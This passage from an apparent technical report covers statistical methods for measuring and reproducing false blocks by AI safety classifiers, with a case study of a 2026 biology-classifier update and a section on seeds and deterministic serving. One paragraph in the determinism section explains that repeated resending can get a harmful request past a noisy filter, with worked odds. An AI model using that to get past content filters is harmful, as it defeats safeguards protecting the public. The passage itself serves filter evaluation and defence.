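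The 87% drop is from 0.38% to 0.05%, but 0.38% is an increase in the share of conversations refused and 0.05% is a share of queries. If the average conversation had eight queries and no conversation had more than one flag, 0.05% of queries would amount to 0.4% of conversations, and the drop would disappear. The classifiers also differed in scope, since the 2025 version covered only chemical weapons and the 2026 version added biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

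Cunningham and colleagues provide a closer comparison, with refusal rates on production traffic for four systems:

| System | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Last-generation classifiers | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system without probes | 0.036% |
| Final system with probes | 0.050% |

By this measure, the final system refused 32% less than the previous generation, but more than the two intermediate versions. The query counts are missing, so we can't tell whether the gap between 0.036% and 0.050% exceeds chance. With 100,000 queries per system, it would be a difference between 36 flags and 50, which could easily be luck. With a million per system, it would be 360 against 500, which is too large to attribute to chance unless the flags were heavily clustered.

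## Sampling, replay and before-and-after comparisons

A tester with a fixed budget can send many different requests once each or fewer requests several times each. Sending each request once is best for estimating the overall block rate. Repeating requests shows whether blocks are persistent or intermittent, and this takes the fewest extra attempts when the tester repeats only requests the filter has already blocked.

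### New requests or repeated attempts

If a tester sends $n$ different requests $m$ times each, the variance of the estimated block rate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat B) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the block probability between requests, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between attempts at the same request. With a budget of $T = nm$ attempts, the expression becomes $(m\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2)/T$, which grows with $m$ unless every request has the same block probability. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for sampling model responses.

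In the earlier mixed case, with 400 requests per million always blocked and 1,000 blocked 10% of the time, $\sigma_b^2$ is 409.75 millionths and $\sigma_w^2$ is 90 millionths. With 200,000 attempts in total, the margin of error is 0.010 percentage points at one attempt per request, 0.020 at five and 0.028 at ten. The margin at ten is more than half the 0.05% rate the tester wants to measure.

Even unlimited repetition removes only the $\sigma_w^2$ term. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit for 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompts. About 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, so for the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%. In the mixed case above, the limit is 9%.

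Repeats become worthwhile when new requests are expensive. If a new request costs $c_p$ to obtain and each attempt costs $c_g$, Zhou and colleagues give the best number of attempts as

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2\,c_p}{\sigma_b^2\,c_g}}$$

If an expert charges $5 to write a prompt and check it against the policy, and each attempt costs one cent, the best number of attempts per prompt in the mixed case is about 10. A provider that draws requests from its own log pays almost nothing for each new request, because reviewers need to read only the ones the filter blocks.

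The uncertainty of an estimate also depends on which prompts it is meant to cover. If a company cares only about the 200 fixed prompts its software sends every day, the choice of prompts adds no sampling error, and only repeated runs can improve the estimate. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling all runs into one interval made the interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

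They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem to estimate the two variances. That works for programming problems, which models often fail, but not for rare blocks. A pilot of 1,000 random requests sent three times each would probably contain no persistent block. Replaying requests that the filter has already blocked solves this.

### Replaying blocked requests

A set of blocked requests is not a random sample of traffic. A request with block probability $p$ enters the set with probability $p$, and the filter then blocks it again with probability $p$. The share of blocked requests that are blocked again on one replay is therefore

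$$R = \frac{\text{E}[p^2]}{\text{E}[p]}$$

and not the overall block rate, $\text{E}[p]$.

Suppose that out of a million harmless requests, the filter always blocks 400 (0.04%) and blocks each of another 100,000 (10%) once in every 1,000 attempts on average. The first pass produces about 400 + 100 = 500 blocks, a rate of 0.05%. If the tester replays those 500 requests, the filter blocks the 400 again and, on average, 0.1 of the other 100. The replay block rate is about 80%, or 1,600 times the first-pass rate.

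The 80% replay block rate correctly shows that about a fifth of the blocks were intermittent, but not how many requests are at risk of an intermittent block. In this example, 100,000 requests are at risk and 400 are always blocked. The mixed case has nearly the same replay block rate with only 1,000 requests at risk. Replaying each blocked request ten times distinguishes the two cases.

| Requests per million | Blocks on the first pass | Blocked again on one replay | Intermittent cases blocked again at least once in ten replays |
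|---|---|---|---|
| 400 always blocked, 100,000 blocked 0.1% of the time | 500 | 400 | 1 of 100 |
| 400 always blocked, 1,000 blocked 10% of the time | 500 | 410 | 65 of 100 |

The replay block rate also gives the variance between requests, since $\sigma_b^2 = B(R - B)$. When blocks are rare, $R$ is almost equal to the intraclass correlation between attempts at the same request. At $R = 0.8$, sending a request five times has a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the five attempts give about as much information as 1.2 separate requests. If 500 blocked requests are each replayed once and 400 are blocked again, the Wilson interval for $R$ is 76% to 83%. Getting similar information by sending a random sample twice would take another million attempts, instead of 500.

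Correct blocks should be removed first, because they tend to recur. If 125 of the 500 blocks were correct and all of them recurred, the 400 repeated blocks would include only 275 of the 375 false ones, and the replay block rate for false blocks would be 73% instead of 80%.

The replays also need the full original context. Each should run in a new conversation, so that sticky routing does not bypass the filter, and the replays should be spread over several days.

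The number of replays a request needs depends on how random the system is. In Larsen's study of refusals by one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label over many responses 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. However, the prompts in that study were harmful, and a majority label would hide rare false blocks, since a request that the filter blocks 10% of the time would be labeled a pass.

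### Sampling by score

A provider can get a more precise estimate from the same number of replays by using the scores that the filter recorded. Suppose it wants to know the block rate on a new type of server and can replay 10,000 requests from a log of a million. It divides the log into two groups, or strata, by original score and samples the risky group much more heavily.

| | Near or above the threshold | Far below the threshold |
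|---|---|---|
| Requests in the log | 2,000 | 998,000 |
| True block rate on the new server | 24% | 0.002% |
| Requests replayed | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Expected blocks in the sample | 240 | 0.18 |
| Logged requests that each replay represents | 2 | 111 |

Each block has to be weighted by the number of logged requests it represents. The 240 blocks near the threshold stand for 480 in the full log, or 0.048% of requests. Adding up the unweighted blocks would give a rate of 2.4%, nearly 50 times too high. The general estimate is

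$$\hat B = \sum_k w_k\,\hat p_k$$

where $w_k$ is stratum $k$'s share of the log and $\hat p_k$ is the block rate in its sample.

In this example, the standard error is 0.005 percentage points, compared with 0.022 for a simple random sample of 10,000. The random sample would need to be about 17 times as large to match that precision.

The gain is smaller if the purpose is to find unexpected blocks. The sample from the large stratum will contain no blocks 84% of the time. When it contains none, the rule of three still allows a block rate of up to 0.033% in that stratum, so the total rate could be about 0.08%. A faulty server that blocks requests regardless of their score would mostly affect the large stratum, where the smallest fraction of requests is sampled.

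Neyman allocation, the textbook rule for dividing a sample, makes each stratum's share proportional to its size times its standard deviation. Here it would assign about 1,600 replays to the small stratum and 8,400 to the large one. But the rule depends on the block rates that the tester is trying to find. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a small pilot can make an estimated Neyman allocation less efficient than an equal split. Blocks are so rare here that a pilot of 1,000 requests from the large stratum would contain none 98% of the time, and the rule would then assign no requests to that stratum.

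Importance sampling gives each request its own chance of selection, usually higher for a higher score, and divides each result by that chance. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combined it with strata to estimate classifiers' error rates when human labels are scarce. On a set of handwritten digits with a 1% error rate, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones. On a small set of breast cancer cases, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combination needed about 40% fewer labels. But on another set of digits, the combination did worse than importance sampling alone.

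A simpler design takes the same number of items from each band of classifier scores. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) used this design to check a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages in notes of conversations with firms. The team read 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands and reweighted the results. The variance for recall, the share of relevant paragraphs that the classifier finds, was almost three times smaller than with random sampling.

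### Shadow running and paired comparison

A provider can run a new filter in shadow mode, without blocking anything, before switching to it. This measures the filter on real traffic, which can differ a lot from a test set. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, one system's refusal rate was almost twice the other's.

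The production figures come from the first week after each system's deployment, so the two systems scored different traffic. In a shadow run, the old and new filters can score the same requests at the same time, and the comparison then depends only on the requests where they disagree. Suppose they both score a million requests:

| | New filter blocks | New filter passes |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter blocks | 400 | 100 |
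| Old filter passes | 40 | 999,460 |

McNemar's test compares the two kinds of disagreement. With $b$ requests blocked only by the old filter and $c$ blocked only by the new one,

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{60^2}{140} = 25.7$$

If the filters had the same block rate, a difference this large would occur less than once in a million comparisons. A tester who ignored the pairing would compare 500 blocks with 440 and get a borderline p-value of 0.05. For small counts, an exact binomial test on $b$ and $c$ is safer. The test assumes independent pairs, so the tester should use one request per conversation.

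Pairing helps because the 400 persistent blocks cancel out. If all the blocks were scattered at random, the filters would almost never block the same request. Of a million requests, about 500 would be blocked only by the old filter and 440 only by the new one, and McNemar's test would be no more powerful than the unpaired comparison. This follows from Miller's formula for paired differences, in which the gain from pairing depends on the covariance between the two systems' average scores on the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the two sources of noise in the same way and reports that paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller.

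The new filter may have fixed none of the 100 requests that only the old filter blocked. To check, the tester can run the old filter a second time on the same traffic. If its replay block rate is 80%, it will also pass about 100 of the 500 requests it blocked before, and block about 100 others. The new filter blocks the same 400 persistent cases but produces fewer intermittent blocks, 40 instead of 100.

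*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, which compares a model with itself, in its method for detecting changes in behaviour. It also fixes equivalence bounds (the largest differences the tester would consider unimportant) in advance. To show that a new filter is no worse, a provider could choose a bound of 0.01 percentage points, or 100 blocks per million. The claim holds if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the bound. A non-significant difference would not be enough, because a very small test almost never finds a significant one.

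The same selection effect can make an unchanged filter look improved. An engineer who replays last month's 500 blocked requests through a new filter and counts 400 blocks might report a 20% reduction, even though the old filter would also have blocked only 400 on replay. Replaying only blocked requests also misses requests that the old filter passed but the new one blocks. A fair replay sends both blocked and passed requests through both filters.

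An output classifier in shadow mode has no answer to score if the old filter stops the request before the model answers. A shadow run also cannot measure how users react to real blocks, such as by rewording the request or giving up.

### Extrapolating to rarer blocks

A provider may want to use a small test before launch to predict how often a filter will fail at full scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting harmful outputs. For each test query, the method estimates the probability $p$ that the model produces the harmful behaviour and converts it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extending the line predicts the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

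For example, suppose that one request in 100 has a block probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. Between these two points, $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, and on the fitted line it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The forecast block probability is then 4.6% for the worst request in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

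Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 and came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse forecasts. They tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude and assumed that later queries came from the same distribution as the test queries. Each forecast relies on only ten points, so it can change a lot with the choice of test set.

The method would probably work poorly for persistent false blocks. If the filter always blocks 0.04% of requests and rarely blocks anything else, a test of 1,000 requests has a 67% chance of containing none of the persistent cases, and the line fitted to the other requests would not reveal them. Measuring small probabilities also takes many attempts, since a request with a block probability of 0.1% has a 90% chance of never being blocked in 100 attempts. A provider could instead extrapolate the classifier's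 raw scores towards the threshold, which would need only one attempt per request, but the study did not test this.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They estimated how often a small model would output a particular next token when its input came from a precisely defined random distribution. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token and then reweights them, gave the best estimates. The second-best method, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extends it into the tail. Both methods beat ordinary random sampling.

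Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimated the rarest probabilities as exactly zero because the search found no suitable input. The leading extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Their own method splits a rare event into more common steps and multiplies the probabilities of those steps. For example, if 5% of a filter's scores exceed 0.3, 10% of those exceed 0.4, and 10% of those exceed 0.5, the chance of a score above 0.5 is 0.05%. Which method did best depended on whether underestimates or overestimates were worse.

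These techniques are unnecessary for a block rate of 0.05%. Wu and Hilton allowed each method 65,536 model calls, and a tester who sent that many ordinary requests would expect about 33 blocks. The techniques also need access to the model's internals or an exact probability for each input, which an outside tester does not have. Wu and Hilton's experiments used models with one to four layers and inputs made of independently drawn tokens, which do not resemble real requests. A provider might use the techniques to study blocks rarer than one in 100,000, but none of these three studies tested them on a safety filter.

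### How many requests reveal a change

To compare two block rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, using separate samples of equal size, the tester needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

requests in each. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 0.05% and 0.10%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0015 / 0.0005², or about 47,000 requests per sample. The tester would expect about 24 blocks in one and 47 in the other.

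| Change from 0.05% to | Requests needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 0.20% | 8,700 |
| 0.10% | 47,000 |
| 0.075% | 157,000 |
| 0.06% | 863,000 |

With only 10,000 requests per sample, the test would detect a doubling from 0.05% to 0.10% about 25% of the time, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that the rate had not doubled.

Clustering increases the required sample sizes. With the earlier design effect of 5.95, detecting the doubling would take 280,000 requests per sample. Without clustering, a provider that already knows from a very large log that the old rate was 0.05% needs only about 20,000 new requests. Pairing also reduces the sample size when most blocks are persistent, but it requires both filters to be available, and an outside tester usually loses access to the old one when the provider updates it.

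### Monitoring a rate over time

A provider that watches its block rate every day needs a rule for deciding when a high count is more than chance. A Poisson control chart, a standard tool in factory quality control, sets the limits at

$$\lambda \pm 3\sqrt{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the expected number of blocks per day. With 100,000 requests a day and a block rate of 0.05%, $\lambda$ is 50 and the limits are about 29 and 71. If nothing changes, a count falls outside them about once a year. If the block rate doubles, the chart will almost certainly raise an alarm on the first day. If it rises by only a fifth, to 0.06%, the chance is about 7% a day, so detection takes two weeks on average. If traffic varies from day to day, the provider has to recalculate $\lambda$ for each day's number of requests.

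The chart works badly when the expected count is very small. For a customer who sends 2,000 requests a day, the expected count is one block a day. The lower limit is then below zero, so the chart would raise no alarm even if false blocks stopped. Counting by month gives an expected count of 30 and limits of about 14 and 46.

When blocks cluster in a few long conversations, the daily count varies more than the Poisson formula predicts, which causes false alarms. With a design effect of 4, the standard deviation is twice the Poisson value, and the chart with limits of 29 and 71 would raise a false alarm about every eight days instead of once a year. To account for clustering, the provider can count affected conversations instead of blocks, or estimate the normal variation from past weeks.

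Repeated testing causes false alarms even when each test is calculated correctly. If a tester compares two identical filters and repeats a test at the 5% level each day on all the data collected so far, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14% within five tests and 25% within 20. If each day's test uses only that day's data, the chance over 20 days is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing every policy category and every large customer separately increases the chance of a false alarm further. One simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of planned tests, so that each of 20 tests uses a level of 0.25%.

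Sequential tests allow for constant checking from the start. The statistician Abraham Wald developed one in the 1940s that can decide between block rates of 0.05% and 0.10%:

1. Start a running total at 0.
2. Add 0.693, the logarithm of 0.10/0.05, for every block.
3. Subtract 0.0005 for every request that passes.
4. Stop and accept the higher rate if the total reaches 2.77, or accept the lower rate if it falls to −1.56.

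These limits give a false-alarm risk of about 5% and a power of about 80%, however often the tester checks the results. A run of about 3,100 requests without a block ends the test in favour of the lower rate. On average, the test takes 9,000 to 10,000 requests, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates takes about 16,000.

### The August 2026 biology update

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5's biology classifier and reported that "in our testing" the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. A cut that large almost certainly means the filter changed substantially, but it is harder to determine how much the update reduced false blocks for users.

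Anthropic did not explain the testing in its announcement. It may have run both classifiers on the same live traffic, which would be the strongest design, or replayed old requests. If it replayed only requests that the old classifier had blocked, the selection effect would inflate the result. Suppose the new classifier blocked 75 of 500 such requests, an apparent cut of 85%. If the old classifier would have blocked only 400 of them again, the real cut among these requests would be 81%, from 400 to 75. Both figures would omit requests that the old classifier had allowed but the new one blocked.

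The precision of a percentage reduction also depends on the number of fallbacks behind it. If fallbacks fell from 200 to 30 on equal amounts of traffic, the 95% interval for the reduction would be 78% to 90%. If they fell from 2,000 to 300, it would be 83% to 87%.

The 85% also covers only biology, so the reduction in all fallbacks can differ greatly from one product to another. The shares in this table are invented:

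| Product | Share of fallbacks from biology | Reduction in all fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice app | 90% | 77% |
| General chatbot | 50% | 43% |
| Coding tool | 5% | 4% |

A programmer who read about an 85% cut and then noticed no difference could be right, and so could Anthropic.

Users' behaviour can also hide part of an improvement. Many biologists probably stopped asking after the near-total block at launch. In the earlier workload example, biology makes up 1% of traffic and 3% of biology requests are blocked. An 85% cut would lower that rate to 0.45%. If biology then grew to 3% of traffic, biology blocks would fall by only 55%, from 300 to 135 per million requests. The classifier's improvement would still be 85% for any given mix of questions.

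A simple comparison of fallbacks before and after August 7 would have further problems. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users on June 12, three days after its launch, because of US export controls, and restored access on July 1. This makes the early baseline very short, and the people who used the model in its first three days may differ from those who used it in July. Anthropic also added a stricter cybersecurity classifier at the end of June, which affects any count of total fallbacks. To avoid these problems, a provider can keep a small random share of traffic on the old filter for a few weeks after an update, so that the same news, outages and other changes affect both groups.

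A provider could reduce fallbacks without making its filter more accurate. For example, it could cut them by 85% by turning the filter off for 85% of requests. Anthropic says it verified that its new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement includes no detection rates. To show that a filter has become more accurate, a provider has to report both the false blocks and the share of harmful requests caught, on the same test sets, before and after the change.

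A figure's units can also change when others repeat it. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that medical or biology questions would have 85% fewer interventions, but omitted the words "in our testing". It also reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, whereas Anthropic gave a 60% drop in false positives for its newer cyber safeguards. These are different quantities because interventions include correct blocks.

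If the block rate for ordinary biology questions fell from 3% to 0.45%, outsiders could have detected the direction of the change with 80% power by sending only about 400 questions before the update and 400 after it, but they would have had to send the first 400 before August 7. The earlier test with 120 exam questions could have served as a baseline for some subjects, but its report is undated, so readers cannot be sure which version of the classifier was tested.

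## Reproducing a reported block: retries, seeds and recorded state

When a user reports a false block, the usual first step is to send the request again. If it goes through, the block was not persistent, but it could still be common. For a request with block probability $p$ and independent attempts, the number of further attempts that gives a 95% chance of at least one more block is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

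| Block probability | Attempts for a 95% chance of another block | Chance that one retry passes | Chance that ten retries all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 9 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 29 | 90% | 35% |
| 1% | 299 | 99% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99.9% | 99% |

### What a retry proves

A likelihood ratio measures how much a result favours one explanation over another by dividing the result's probability under the first explanation by its probability under the second. A single clean retry rules out the explanation that the filter always blocks a request, provided the request and the filter are unchanged. But if the filter blocks the request 1% of the time, a clean retry has a probability of 99%, compared with 100% if the provider has fixed the problem completely. The likelihood ratio in favour of a complete fix is then only 1.01, so a support engineer who closes a ticket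 as "cannot reproduce" after one clean retry has almost no evidence that the problem is gone.

Ten clean retries make a block probability of 30% unlikely, but anything up to 26% remains plausible at the 95% level.

A second block is much stronger evidence, because it is 100 times as likely if the filter always blocks the request as if it blocks it 1% of the time. In the earlier mixed case, 400 of 500 blocks were persistent and the other 100 came from requests with a 10% chance of being blocked. A second block would then raise the chance that the block is persistent from 80% to 98%.

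The table assumes independent attempts, but retries made within a minute of each other often aren't independent. In the earlier example, the filter blocks a request on only one of two processing paths, and the server uses that path 30% of the time. Ten quick retries may all take the same path, in which case the chance that they all pass is 70%, the same as for a single retry. Ten retries at unrelated times would all pass only 2.8% of the time.

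Retrying a long context many times is expensive. Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5, so sending a 50,000-token coding session 299 times would cost about $75 for input without caching discounts, and sending it 2,995 times about $750. A provider that logged the filter's score can often learn more from that score than from retrying. A score of 0.499 against a threshold of 0.500 suggests an intermittent block, while a score of 0.9 suggests a persistent one.

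### What the advice to retry hides

Support staff have good reason to recommend a retry. In *Getting request violated model provider acceptance policy*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user got a policy error after asking for a text file of common English words. The person who replied called the request harmless and the block a false positive from Anthropic's filter. They advised a retry because such blocks are "often transient", and asked the user to write again if the block persisted after retries and on other models.

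Retrying is the quickest way for the user to get back to work, but it means support will hear mostly about persistent blocks. In the mixed case, intermittent blocks make up 100 of 500, or 20%. If every user retries once and reports only a second block, support receives 410 reports, of which 10 (2.4%) concern intermittent blocks. If users retry twice before reporting, the share falls to about 0.2%. An engineer reading these reports would conclude that nearly all false blocks are persistent, whatever the true mixture.

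Some software retries without telling the user. According to Anthropic's error guide for Claude Code, the program resends a request once if the output content filter stops the response before the model has finished thinking or started any text or tool call. It shows the block only if the filter stops the second response too. This doesn't hide persistent blocks, but it makes intermittent ones appear less often. If the attempts are independent, a request with block probability $p$ shows the user a block with probability $p^2$, so 10% becomes 1% and 1% becomes 0.01%.

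The retry rules also change between versions. Before version 2.1.239, Claude Code could resend a request that an organisation's own policy check had denied. Newer versions do not, because the denial concerns the content of the request. Two users on different versions can therefore report different numbers of blocks from the same filter.

### What a seed fixes

A seed is the starting number of a random number generator, and it fixes the sequence of draws that a server uses to choose tokens. If the next word of an answer is "fix" with probability 0.98 and "attack" with probability 0.02, the server draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "fix" if it is below 0.98. A draw of 0.985 gives "attack", and a server that starts from the same seed will draw 0.985 again.

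Even with a fixed seed, token probabilities can shift with batch size, hardware or software version. If rounding moves the boundary from 0.9800 to 0.9801, a draw of 0.985 still gives "attack", but a draw of 0.98005 now gives "fix". The chance of landing in that gap is one in 10,000. If a shift of this size occurs at every step of a 1,000-token answer, the chance that at least one token changes is about 10%, and everything after that token may differ.

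The random numbers used for a request can also change if the request moves to another position in the batch while the server is answering it, as Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoRun*. They tie the random generator to the request rather than to its position, so the request receives the same draws wherever it moves.

None of the large commercial services offers a firm guarantee:

- **Google.** Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes the seed as a "best effort" setting and does not guarantee identical output. The server uses a random seed unless the developer sets one.
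- **OpenAI.** OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) promised "(mostly) consistent outputs" and introduced `system_fingerprint`, a code that changes when OpenAI alters its systems. OpenAI has since archived the guide. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that the older Chat Completions interface marks the seed as deprecated and the newer Responses interface lacks it. Users in another thread, *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, got varying answers and an empty fingerprint.
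- **Microsoft.** Microsoft documents a seed for OpenAI models on its Azure service, with an example that uses GPT-4o.
- **Anthropic.** Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that changes the temperature or the two related sampling settings, `top_p` and `top_k`, so a developer cannot turn sampling down to make the answers more repeatable.

The observations in the two OpenAI threads come from users, not the company. Even a working fingerprint would help explain a vanished block only if it also changed whenever the provider updated the filter.

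When an output classifier blocks an answer, the seed can reproduce that answer only if someone recorded it at the time. A seed chosen afterwards just produces another answer. The seed makes no difference to an input classifier that returns a score, because it reads the prompt, not the model's answer.

Reusing one seed also makes an estimate of the block probability unreliable. In the earlier login-form example, one answer in 50 demonstrates an attack, and the filter always blocks that answer. A hundred attempts with seed 42 would produce close to 100 blocks or close to none, depending on which answer the seed selects. A hundred attempts with different seeds would produce about two blocks. A tester should use a new seed for each attempt and record it.

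If the provider stored the blocked answer, it is better to run the filter on that exact text again than to ask the model for a new answer. If the filter blocks the stored text in 100 of 100 runs, the variation came from the model. The provider can then generate 100 new answers to see how often the model writes something similar. The overall block probability is roughly the share of similar answers multiplied by the filter's chance of blocking them. If 2 of the 100 new answers are similar, that is 2% × 100%, or 2%.

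### Batch-invariant serving and its cost

Batch-invariant serving removes the largest remaining source of variation, the effect of other people's requests on the order in which the server adds numbers. In vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, the operator turns it on by setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` before starting the server (vLLM, *Batch Invariance*). With a seed, the output should then be repeatable even at a temperature of 0.7. The feature is still in beta, and vLLM lists the models on which it has been validated. SGLang, a competing program, offers a similar deterministic mode.

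Fixing the order of additions slows the server because it can't use the fastest method for each batch size. Thinking Machines Lab timed its 2025 prototype on 1,000 short answers from a model with 8 billion parameters. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with an improved attention kernel took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode.

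Later measurements on larger systems were less encouraging. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran models with 30 and 70 billion parameters on four GPUs and found that the deterministic modes of both programs took several times as long per token under some loads. Their system keeps the fast kernels but fixes in advance the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) protect only the requests that need it. They give the protected request a fixed-size slot in a fixed-size batch, so that its arithmetic stays the same whatever the other requests contain.

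| System | Measured cost compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab prototype, 2025 | 1.6 to 2.1 times the total time |
| SGLang deterministic mode, measured by LMSYS in 2025 | 34% slowdown on average |
| SGLang deterministic mode, measured by Xin and colleagues in 2026 | 1.59 to 6.34 times the time per output token |
| vLLM batch-invariant mode, measured by Xin and colleagues in 2026 | 2.83 to 10.3 times the time per output token |
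| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the time per output token |
| BlockLock, version with fixed rows | 0.5% to 0.8% more time |

These figures come from different models, hardware and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the systems. BlockLock, for instance, uses ordinary PyTorch batching as its baseline, and its guarantee holds only while the batch size stays the same.

In standard deterministic modes, one request that requires a deterministic answer can slow down every other request in its batch. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together on SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the batch's throughput fell to 415. Their alternative generates tokens the fast way, recomputes them in fixed-size groups, and goes back to the last matching token if the two versions differ. More than half of the requests needed no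 correction. Gond and colleagues suggest that the slowdown explains why operators used deterministic serving mostly for debugging and verification. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) later described using batch-invariant kernels throughout a model's training and serving "with minimal performance overhead", so speed may be less of an obstacle for a developer that writes its own kernels.

Switching the mode on does not guarantee identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared raw next-token scores bit by bit under different serving conditions. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list of validated models, both programs' modes produced mismatches in every category. One vLLM configuration matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches. Many such mismatches affect only the last digits and would never change a filter's decision,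 but an operator who needs exact replays has to test the particular model and settings.

Even a perfect batch-invariant mode covers only one fixed installation. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover changes in hardware, kernel version, number format or the number of GPUs that share the model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results from identical inputs when a similar list is fixed, including the versions of the serving software and its libraries. Qi and colleagues, however, got different answers from a single request running alone on an NVIDIA H100 until they turned off one attention library. A provider that wants exact replays has to record all these details and check that the installation gives the same result each time.

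### Should a filter be deterministic?

False blocks would be much easier to investigate if the filter were deterministic. Suppose a request includes 64 files and one of them sets off the filter. An engineer can remove half the files, check whether the request is still blocked, and repeat with the half that contains the cause. With a deterministic filter, six tests find the file. If the file causes a block only 10% of the time, each step may take 29 attempts, or 174 in total, and the chance of choosing the wrong half at least once could be as high as 26%. The engineer would have the same problem when checking whether a fix worked.

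Determinism would also make it harder to get past the filter by resending the same request. If the filter blocks a harmful request 84% of the time, someone who sends it ten times has an 83% chance of getting it through at least once. A deterministic input classifier would return the same verdict each time, although an attacker could still reword the request.

The cost of making a filter deterministic depends on its design. If a separate classifier accounted for 5% of a provider's computing costs and determinism halved its speed, the total would rise by about 5%. A linear probe, such as the first stage of Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the main model's activations. Making the probe deterministic would require making the main model deterministic too, which would cost far more.

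Most of the published slowdowns also concern generating answers token by token, whereas a classifier that returns a score processes a text in one pass. The slowdown for that pass depends heavily on the kernel. Thinking Machines Lab lost about 20% of matrix multiplication speed, while Gond and colleagues measured a 63% loss with the lab's kernel on one matrix size.

The main objection to determinism is that it makes a block repeatable without making it correct. Qin and colleagues' formal definition likewise allows a perfectly deterministic system to produce the wrong output. In the earlier threshold example, a noisy filter has about a 16% chance of blocking a request that scores 0.499. A deterministic version would block it always or never, depending on the rounding. The total number of false blocks would hardly change, but users whose requests fell on the wrong side of the threshold could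 no longer get through by retrying.

Deterministic tests can also mislead if production is not deterministic. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that a safety test which examines only a model's most likely answer creates an "illusion of robustness", because harmful answers may appear when the model samples. The argument applies equally to false blocks. In the example with two processing paths, a deterministic test that always takes the harmless path will pass the request every time, while the production filter blocks 30% of attempts.

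This second objection is much weaker if the provider runs the same deterministic filter in production. The filter then gives the same verdict on a given text in replay and in production, and only the model's answers still need sampling. Determinism therefore seems worth the modest overhead for a separate classifier that returns a score. Until the production filter is deterministic, a provider should use deterministic replays to find the cause of a block and ordinary replays to measure how often it happens.

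### Reporting k blocks in n attempts

It is better to report $k$ blocks in $n$ attempts, together with the conditions, than to write "it happened again" or "it works for me", which are hard to use as evidence. For example, a report might say, "The filter blocked 3 of 20 replays, sent from the user's account between 3 and 5 November." The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the block probability is then 3% to 38%. This interval is wide, but it rules out both a persistent block and a block probability of one in a thousand.

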